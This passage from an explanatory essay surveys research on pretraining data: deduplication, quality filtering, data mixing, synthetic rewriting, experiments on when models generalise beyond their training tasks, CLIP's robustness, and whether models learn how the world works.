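4. They kept only the pages that a quality classifier rated as educational. These 1.3 trillion tokens are FineWeb-Edu.

A developer building a general-purpose model then adds other sources, such as code and mathematics, and gives each one a weight that sets its share of the training.

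Removing duplicates means catching near copies as well as exact ones. The team's software turned the five-word sequences in each page into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as copies if all eight numbers matched in any group. If two pages share a fraction $s$ of their sequences, the chance of a match is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

which is 77% when $s$ is 0.75 and only 5% when $s$ is 0.5.

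When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting from the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. A model trained on the result did little better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% that survived was worse training data than the 90% removed, and it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and turn up again in later snapshots, so a page that appears often is more likely to be good. The team got better results by removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

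To build the quality classifier, the team had the language model Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained a second model, which takes much less compute to run, to imitate those scores, and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher.

### How much selection saves

Penedo and colleagues trained identical models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, its subset of educational pages. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33% for the model trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a test of school science, the scores were 57% and 46%. Training on FineWeb-Edu also took 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took 300 billion tokens with Matrix, another open dataset.

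In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a larger comparison. They fixed the models, training recipes and 53 tests so that only the data could differ. Researchers could select from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. The main score runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. A 1.4-billion-weight model trained on cleaned web text scored 27.5. Keeping only the most-linked pages lowered the score to 26.1, while selecting pages with a simple classifier based on words and word pairs raised it to 30.2.

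The classifier learns from examples of good text, and the choice of examples mattered a great deal. In tests with a larger model, examples from Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7, and examples from pages linked on Reddit, much like GPT-2's training data, led to 34.7. The best examples were a mix of answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and they led to a score of 41.0. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of little use for picking training data.

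The team used this classifier to build a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. A model with 7 billion weights, trained mostly on this dataset plus some code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. Meta used its own training recipe, so the data may not explain all of the difference in compute.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a better-controlled figure. It ranks web pages by their similarity to the practice questions that come with ten standard benchmarks and compares selection methods across more than 500 models. Models trained without this selection needed 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same scores, and those trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much.

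### When the whole crawl wins

These savings depend on having plenty of text left after filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. The researchers took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, including one that followed the DCLM-Baseline method and kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, making as many passes over the text as helped, and measured how well the models predicted three cleaner collections of text.

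With a model of 15 million weights, training on the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to match training on four of the five filtered sets. But with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five, partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon uses up.

A larger pool of text delays the crossover. For a model with a billion weights, unfiltered text overtook moderately filtered text after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Extending this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that all 240 trillion tokens would beat the filtered version at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, and is extrapolated from pools less than a 20,000th of the size. They expect filtering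 to remain important wherever compute is the limit. In the benchmark-matching experiments, the best share of text to keep also rose with compute, from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$.

Large models may tolerate bad text because they have room to learn it separately from everything else. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding documents with their words in random order. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million weights eventually did better when trained on normal text plus twice as much scrambled text than on the normal text alone. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Fluent text that states the wrong capital would presumably do harm, but a brief check of the crawl found far more pages supporting correct answers than contradicting them.

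The better explanation for these results is that the unfiltered crawl has more to learn from. They don't show that its natural proportions are valuable, because adding the scrambled text changed those proportions drastically and still helped.

### Rewriting what the filter throws away

Developers can also get more from a crawl by having a language model rewrite its weaker pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common methods, rewriting a page in clearer prose and turning it into questions and answers.

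*Recycling the Web* (2025) rewrote pages that filters had discarded and mixed them with good originals. Compared with filtered web text alone, the mix raised the average score on 22 tests by 1.0 point for a model with 1 billion weights and by 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. It also worked better than doubling the amount of web text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which comes from a company that prepares training data for others, reports that careless rewriting can fail to improve scores or can lower them. It also reports that a model with 3 billion weights trained on its rewritten text beat one with 8 billion trained on Cosmopedia, an earlier synthetic dataset.

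Rewriting changes how a page presents its information and may add some information from the rewriting model's training data. It can't add a subject that is missing from both the page and that training data.

### Choosing a weight for each source

Once the sources are clean, a developer has to decide how much of each to use. The default is to follow their sizes, as in the "Natural" baseline. To improve on this, researchers train small models on different mixes and fit a formula, known as a data mixing law, that predicts the loss on each kind of text. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the final step as finding the mix $h$ that minimises

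$$\sum_i w_i L_i(h)$$

where $L_i(h)$ is the predicted loss on text of kind $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that kind matters to the developer. The developer has to choose $w$, so the best mix depends on a purpose, just as the choice of a sampling frame does.

Weighting data sources in a way that reliably helps has been difficult. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that no method they examined consistently beat uniform sampling, which gives every source the same share. They attributed this to formulas that ignore how sources affect one another.

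Another problem is that favouring a small source can mean repeating it. Suppose code makes up 1% of a trillion-token collection, and a developer wants it to make up 10% of a trillion-token training run. The model must then read all the code ten times, and *LinMix* (2026) notes that the returns diminish after a few passes. This may be why *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that weighting its specialised sources by size worked better than weighting them equally when the sources were small, but worse when they were large.

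A small trial run may never repeat the code, so it can make the 10% share look better than it will be at full scale. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes the failure of some mixture experiments to scale to this kind of difference. The K2-Horizon team's forecasts reversed the order of two mixes for a larger model, so the better mix can depend on model size. Small trials have been more reliable for comparing whole datasets. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data, the scores of 412-million-weight models correlated at 0.84 with those of 7-billion-weight models.

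### What happens when sources are mixed

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on a mix of sources gives a model the strengths of each. They used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and gathered 5 to 15 million captioned images from each of six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web. They tested the models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and on four variations of it, including sketches and objects seen from unusual angles.

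They measured a model's robustness by comparing its accuracy on a variation with that of other models that are equally accurate on ImageNet. When they plotted accuracy on the variation against accuracy on ImageNet, on a suitable scale, models trained on the same source fell along a line. A higher line means accuracy drops less when the images change. No source had the highest line on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches, for example, and Reddit on unusual angles.

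Mixing Flickr images with LAION, one of the web collections, produced a line between those of the two sources, and changing the ratio moved it smoothly from one to the other. Doubling the total to 30 million images barely moved it.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this must happen in a simplified mathematical model. Suppose training on a source gives the learner a signal of strength $a$ for recognising sketches and $b$ for recognising photographs. The slope of its line is then proportional to $a/b$. Mixing two sources equally gives a slope proportional to

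$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{b_1+b_2}$$

which always lies between $a_1/b_1$ and $a_2/b_2$ when the signals are positive. If the sources have ratios of 3/5 and 1/5, the mix has a ratio of 4/10.

So mixing diluted the best source, but only in this sense of robustness. A larger mixed dataset can still make a model more accurate on both photographs and sketches by moving it further along the line. A mix also does better than the worse of its two sources, which helps when someone doesn't know what kind of images the model will be used on. The datasets were also small compared with the 400 million images OpenAI used to train the original CLIP.

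Li and colleagues later found a similar pattern for accuracy in text. They replaced a third of each of four web datasets with a standard blend of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. The last column below shows what the blend would have to score alone if a mix's score were the weighted average of its parts' scores.

| Web dataset | Score alone | Score with the blend | Implied score of the blend |
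|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 30 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 | 29 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | 29 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | 27 |

The blend improved the three weaker datasets and made the best one worse, as dilution would predict. This gives some support to the 2022 result, although it concerns average scores, not robustness. The tests also favoured general language skills. The same team added code and mathematics to its largest training run to make the model more broadly useful.

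### Aiming for even performance

Average scores can hide a source on which the model does badly. Distributionally robust optimisation deals with this by training the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently does worst on:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_k$ for its loss on group $k$. For text, this would concentrate training on random passwords, which always have a high loss, and the model would learn nothing.

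DoReMi, a method that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by comparing the model with a reference model. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) explains that DoReMi trains a small proxy model and measures how much higher its loss is than the reference model's on each source. Suppose the proxy's loss on code is 2.3 and the reference model's is 2.0, while on passwords their losses are 5.02 and 5.00. DoReMi gives more weight to code, where the larger gap suggests the proxy still has something to learn. It then averages these weights over the whole proxy run and uses the result to choose the data for a much larger model.

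Xie and colleagues reported that the larger model matched an ordinary one's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It also predicted every source better, including those given less weight. Later researchers have questioned the method's stability. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply during training. They can take almost a full pass through a corpus of trillions of tokens to settle, which removes much of the benefit of using a proxy that needs little compute.

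Even a stable version would balance performance only across the groups a developer has defined. If web pages form one group, a rare subject within them gets no extra weight, however badly the model does on it.

### What the benchmarks miss

The most serious objection to all these results is that researchers choose filters by their benchmark scores, so the winning filter may only be good for subjects that the benchmarks test. For instance, researchers chose the training examples for the DCLM-Baseline classifier by comparing candidates on benchmarks.

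Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained classifiers to recognise text like that in a small, trusted collection, then trained models on ever smaller top-ranked slices of a web corpus. With several collections, stricter filtering raised scores on school science questions. But in some cases the models became worse at predicting the trusted collection itself than a model trained on unfiltered text. This is direct evidence that such a filter does something other than select text like the trusted collection.

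The explanation lies in how the classifier ranks pages. An ideal classifier ranks them by

$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

which compares how common a kind of page is in the trusted collection with how common it is on the web. Suppose news makes up 4% of both, while physics answers make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. News has a ratio of 1 and physics answers have a ratio of 10, so a strict filter keeps the physics and drops the news, even though news is four times as common in the trusted collection. When Nait Saada and colleagues instead sampled web pages to match a trusted collection of instructions and answers, their models predicted that collection better but scored lower on the science test. On this evidence, part of a filter's benefit comes from *not* giving a representative sample of good text.

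A partial answer to the objection is to select data for one set of benchmarks and test on another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected data for 39 varied benchmarks, and the resulting models matched or beat models trained on data from the usual filters on ten different benchmarks. So the gains aren't confined to the tests that guided the selection. However, when data were selected for those ten standard benchmarks themselves, scores on them rose but broader abilities suffered. Benchmarks that weren't used for selection are also likely to cover the same kinds of subjects as other benchmarks.

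FineWeb-Edu offers the clearest sign that selecting data can harm performance elsewhere. Its classifier increased the share of pages about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. The resulting model predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than the FineWeb model did, but was generally worse on Reddit forums, a set of African-American English tweets and several broad collections of web text. Penedo and colleagues had already set the classifier's threshold to balance results on tests of knowledge and reasoning against results on others, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

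Filters can also remove whole areas of knowledge before anyone judges quality. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the English-language filter alone removed 72% of the text. They cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao, which found that aggressive filtering can lower performance. Gao suspected Goodhart's law, meaning that a proxy for quality becomes less reliable when data are selected too strongly on it.

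Filtering is most likely to remove rare facts. If a filter keeps 2% of pages at random, a fact that appears on 200 pages has only about a 2% chance of disappearing, but a fact that appears on 20 pages has a 67% chance. Real filters don't choose at random, so a rare fact about chemistry is probably more likely to survive than one about a village bus service. Losing either would barely change a model's score on a general test of academic knowledge, so measuring the loss would require questions written from the discarded pages.

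## Whether varied training produces ability beyond the training data

If a village bus timetable is missing from a model's training data, general ability can't let the model recite it, but might let the model read it correctly once someone pastes it into the input. People who think broad training data is enough expect variety to teach procedures like reading a timetable, which work on cases the data never contained. Sceptics suspect that variety mostly makes more cases familiar, so that a model seems able to handle anything only because testers struggle to find something its training left out.

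Both accounts predict that broader training will raise test scores. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to know exactly what the training data contained, which is easiest with artificial tasks.

### Learning from a limited number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained Transformers on tasks they could count. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. Each example pairs a list of eight inputs, $x$, with a target, the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ plus random noise. A sequence has up to 16 such pairs, all from one task. The model predicts each target from its inputs and the earlier pairs, so it has to learn each task in context.

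Before training, the team drew a fixed set of tasks at random. Every training sequence had fresh inputs and noise, but its hidden list always came from this set. The team then tested the model on newly drawn lists and compared its predictions with those of two standard formulas.

The memorising predictor keeps a copy of every training task $w_i$. It weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far and takes the average:

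$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error that task $i$ makes on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. Nothing can beat this predictor on the training tasks. Ridge regression ignores the training tasks and fits the examples directly, with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

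where $X$ holds the inputs seen so far and $y$ the targets. Nothing can beat it, on average, on new tasks drawn in the same way.

For example, suppose each task is to multiply the input by a fixed number, and training used only the multipliers 2 and 5. The new task multiplies by 3, and the model is given 16 examples in which an input of 1 gives an output of 3. The memorising predictor estimates the multiplier as 2, the closest one it has stored, while ridge regression estimates 2.95.

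With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. The team also varied how many sequences the model saw from each task and found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Just below the threshold, seeing more sequences from the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression and made it worse on new tasks, whereas above it the extra sequences made it better on new tasks.

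The model above the threshold was trained on 128 million sequences from $2^{15}$ tasks, so each task appeared about 3,900 times and the model had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. Memorising would have lowered its training loss, but it learned a general method that was slightly less accurate on the training tasks.

The threshold also grew slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for lists of 8 numbers, $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, so it doubled each time the list length doubled. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with list length, so a learner that had to cover that space would soon need an impossible number of tasks. This slow growth is the experiment's best evidence for the view that wide data are enough, although it rests on three lengths.

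However, the new tasks were unfamiliar only in a limited sense, because the team drew them from the same distribution as the training tasks.

### Tasks from a region that training left out

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used almost the same set-up but left a whole region of tasks out of training. They gave every hidden list, treated as a vector, the same length, so each task is a direction, or a point on a sphere. On a globe, the training tasks would be all the points within some angle of the North Pole, so 90° covers the northern hemisphere and 180° covers the whole globe. They trained 12 models, one for each angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on tasks all the way to the South Pole.

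Models trained on angles below about 120° did well inside their training region and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did equally well everywhere, including near the South Pole, where each task is nearly the reverse of the tasks at the centre of the training region. Adding noise to the targets raised this threshold to about 135°. Neither the number of layers in the network nor the number of dimensions affected the threshold.

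The main experiments used ten dimensions, where most of a sphere lies near its equator. Tasks within 120° of the North Pole therefore cover about 94% of the sphere, compared with 75% of an ordinary globe. Even 105°, which is short of the change, covers 78%. Models trained out to 120° had thus trained on most of the possible tasks and lacked only the most dissimilar few per cent. A model that only matched new tasks to old ones would still have failed there, because the nearest training task to one at the South Pole is 60° away.

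Given only a few examples, models trained on a small region beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks from that region. Least squares needs about ten examples to determine ten unknown numbers, while a model trained only on answers near the North Pole can make a good guess with fewer. Narrow training rewarded this shortcut, and a general method did better only when wider training made the shortcut unreliable enough.

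Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks as well as the angle, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new ones from the same region but no others. Only models trained on enough tasks from a wide enough region did well everywhere. A developer who only counts tasks or environments is therefore not measuring how varied they are, which also mattered here.

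All the new tasks in this experiment were still weighted sums, so handling them is closer to the Go network coping with a new board size after training on many sizes than to the network learning chess. The paper cites other studies in which Transformers failed when the inputs changed instead of the tasks. It also cites failures on kinds of functions absent from training, even when the training tasks were diverse.

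### Why models switch from memorising to generalising

One possible explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorise, as in Branwen's example of addition. If so, a bigger network should keep memorising for longer. The results of Raventós and colleagues only partly support this. Making their smaller Transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed, but widening their larger one had no effect.

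In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found a different cause in a small network. They trained it to label an item after showing it a sequence of 100 labelled items that included the same one. The network could memorise every item's label, or learn to find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. Only copying would work for items that weren't in the training set. The network memorised when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to copy when the set had far more.

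Their analysis treats memorising and copying as the work of two largely separate parts of the network, which learn at different speeds. The copying part makes almost no progress for a long time and then forms abruptly. The memorising part improves gradually, and takes longer when there are more items. If it finishes first, too few errors remain to train the copying part, so copying never develops. Copying appears when there are too many items to memorise before the copying part forms. Near the threshold, networks trained on the same number of items ended up either memorising or copying depending on their random starting weights, with few in between.

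*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), found that both explanations applied to one two-layer Transformer. The network was trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of each next symbol from the current one. It could identify which stored chain had produced a sequence, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

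| Number of chains in training | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorised the chains |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | Generalised to new chains, then drifted into memorising if training went on long enough |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalised and, by the researchers' estimate, would keep doing so |

The lower threshold depended on which part learned faster. When the researchers slowed down the part that generalises, without changing the data or the size of the network, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped the network memorise by identifying the chain in each input, the threshold rose about tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold to how many chains the network can store, but had to extrapolate to find that threshold because memorising took longer as the number of chains grew.

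These experiments support part of the case against the learning method. The same varied data can produce a network that memorises or one that generalises, depending on how quickly parts of the network learn and when training stops. Whether the data is varied enough therefore depends partly on how the network is trained. Nobody can say whether a frontier model is above or below such a threshold for a given skill, because there is no agreed way to divide web text into tasks and count them.

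### When more variety doesn't help

In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) asked how the training tasks should relate to the tasks a model will face. They derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified Transformer on weighted-sum tasks, in the limit of very long lists.

Suppose each task is to use the size and age of houses to predict their prices in a different city. Across the training cities, the effect of size varies a great deal but the effect of age hardly varies. A model trained on them learns to estimate the effect of size from each city's examples, but to use nearly the same effect of age everywhere. It will then do badly in cities where age has an unusual effect.

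A simple measure of this mismatch is the ratio of each effect's variance among the test cities to its variance among the training cities, averaged over the effects. Suppose the training variances are 1.8 for the effect of size and 0.2 for the effect of age. If the test cities vary in the same way, the mismatch is 1. If only the effect of size varies among the test cities, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2/1.8$, or about 0.56. If only the effect of age varies, with the same variance, the mismatch is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2/0.2 = 5$.

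When the team trained a more realistic two-layer Transformer and tested it on many sets of tasks, this simple measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the model's error. The measure from the team's formula, which also accounts for noise and a limited number of training tasks, had a rank correlation of 0.99.

When the training tasks match the test tasks poorly, adding more tasks from the same training distribution can increase the error. In the example, data from more cities of the same kind would presumably make the model more confident that age can be taken for granted.

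Training on a different distribution from the test is sometimes better. When training tasks were scarce, the simplified model did better if its training tasks varied even more than the test tasks along the few most important directions, because it learned those directions well instead of learning all of them badly. The advantage faded as the number of training tasks grew. So even if we knew exactly how often each situation occurs in the world, a training sample that doesn't match those frequencies might work better.

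A model trained on text has to learn facts as well as procedures. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built an artificial language with 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, and ten templates in which a fact could appear. They varied the number of templates each fact appeared in during training from one to nine, then tested whether a small Transformer could recall the fact in the remaining templates.

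The model took longer to learn facts that had appeared in many templates, but it could eventually recall them in new templates. It was quicker to learn facts that had appeared in only one or two, but in some versions of the language it never learned to recall them outside those templates, however long it trained. When training was short, an intermediate number of templates worked best.

The network was already capable of a general solution. Behnia and colleagues took the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back from a model trained on varied data, and held them fixed in a new model. The rest of the new model could then learn from the less varied data to recall facts in new templates. In this case, variety affected which solution training found, and a better training method might have found the same solution with less variety.

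### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar images

Artificial tasks show that variety can produce general methods, but not that it did so in models trained on the web. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, is a good test case because it was unusually robust. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new photographs, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost about 6.

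CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and many people suspected that learning from language made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one kind of model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The models trained with text were no more robust to changed images than the others, by the same measure that *Quality Not Quantity* used.

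They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset that does make CLIP more robust, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They trained a model on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one category name.

| Training on the Flickr images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on changed images |
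|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then category names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of its training images made CLIP robust, and that captions helped mainly by making such varied images easy to collect. The result fits both accounts of what variety does. The web images could have taught CLIP to recognise a dog in any style, or they could have included plenty of drawings of dogs.

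### CLIP without drawings

A 2023 study tried to settle this by removing images from CLIP's training data that closely resembled those in the tests. CLIP still did well, which seemed to be evidence of a general ability. But the study removed only near copies, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that the training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions.

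They therefore tried to remove the whole category. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a large web collection, and used most of these to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. The classifiers picked out 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from about 200 million images. They cleaned the standard test sets in the same way, then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images.

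| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, when its training data contained none. Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. At every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on photographs was only about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on a random sample of the same size. Much of CLIP's apparent generalisation to renditions therefore came from having renditions in its training data.

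The models did learn something from the photographs that carried over, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among a hundred or more categories. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of photographs in another experiment, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on that kind of image. This generality is more useful than the 17.8% suggests, because a developer who discovers a gap can fill it with less data.

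Some of the 17.8% may itself come from coverage, because the team set the photograph classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted were photographs, which could leave a million other images among the 57 million. However, the models were small by current standards, and the experiment can't rule out that a much larger one would get more from photographs alone. The gap stayed steady across a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes, which suggests that more data of the same kind wouldn't help much, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of a bigger network or a different training method.

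### The same question in language models

Prasanna Mayilvahanan, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues did related work on text in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). They studied how a language model's loss on its training distribution relates to its loss on other text and on tests. The relation usually follows a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

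where $E_{\text{train}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the losses that would remain however good the model became, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the steepness and shape of the curve. Making a model larger or training it for longer moves it along the curve. The researchers wanted to know what would move it to a different one.

Changing the pretraining data changed how well models with the same training loss did on a given test. Changing the size of the model or the training settings had little effect, and so did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, which processes text very differently. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss will therefore do about equally well on a given test, even if they differ in most other ways.

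This finding counts against the view that a new architecture will generalise better from the same text. However, all the models learned by predicting the next token with standard training procedures, so the finding doesn't cover the changes Sutskever and Patel have in mind, such as a different objective or a way to keep learning during use. A better architecture can also be valuable while staying on the same curve, because it can reach a low loss with less computing power.

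### Common and rare concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Vishaal Udandarao, Ameya Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 image models. Performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count. If broad training taught only general procedures, a model's accuracy on a subject would depend little on how often the subject appeared in training.

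On such a line, each gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. If having ten times as many examples of a bird species adds 10 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 10,000 adds 20 points, and gaining another 20 requires going from 10,000 to a million.

Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in a 2023 study of language models. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, it did worse on the corresponding questions, so the pattern doesn't arise only because questions about famous subjects are easier.

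Neither result shows that a model lacks general ability. People also know more about subjects they encounter often, and no procedure can give them a fact they were never told. A fairer test uses a task where frequency in the training data shouldn't matter, because the same steps solve every case.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It seems to have relied partly on guessing what the message was likely to be.

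Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should make them depend less on such guesses. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was likely. This two-year-old result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. A current model can also write and run a short program that decodes the cipher equally well for any message.

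For tasks that no short program can do, the effect has become harder to measure. Counting how often a concept appears in a fixed set of web pages no longer covers everything a model has practised, because models generate many of their own examples during reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team's trouble with unfamiliar harness formats suggests that familiarity still matters for a 2026 model, at least in how it uses tools. A developer could measure how much it matters by removing one kind of language task from every stage of training and then testing the model on it, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.

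## Whether text, images and video reveal how the world works

Someone who studied a million photographs of a clock face could work out that the minute hand turns twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. They could then predict the next photograph without knowing about gears or springs, but they would not expect the clock to stop when the spring ran down. Text, images and video also record things whose workings are mostly hidden. A model that can recover those workings could handle situations missing from its training data. If it learns only the regularities in the data, broader data will help mainly by covering more situations.

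### Two records of one world

The best-known argument that text and images reveal how the world works compares models trained on each. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that these models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. If models trained on different kinds of data develop the same internal representation, its most likely source is the world that produced the data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that broad training should speed up this convergence, because each extra task rules out some ways of representing the data.

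They also work through an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. In that world, some training methods give two items $a$ and $b$ a similarity of about

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is how often they occur close together. Suppose snow is present 1% of the time, skis 0.5%, and both together 0.4%. The fraction is then 80, meaning that the pair occurs 80 times as often as it would by chance. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on descriptions would both arrive at that number.

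Even in this ideal case, the models learn only which things occur together. The formula gives the same value if $a$ and $b$ change places, so it can't show whether snow causes people to take out their skis or the skis cause the snow. It also has no term for anyone's actions.

To test the hypothesis on real models, the team used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten images that a vision model considered most similar and the ten whose captions a language model considered most similar. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

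$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $k$ is 10, and each $N(i)$ is a list of image $i$'s neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16. This means they shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

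### What later tests found

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. They usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Some similarity measures also give wider networks higher scores by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence then disappeared from measures that compare the overall layout of two representations, but measures that compare which items are neighbours still showed agreement between models.

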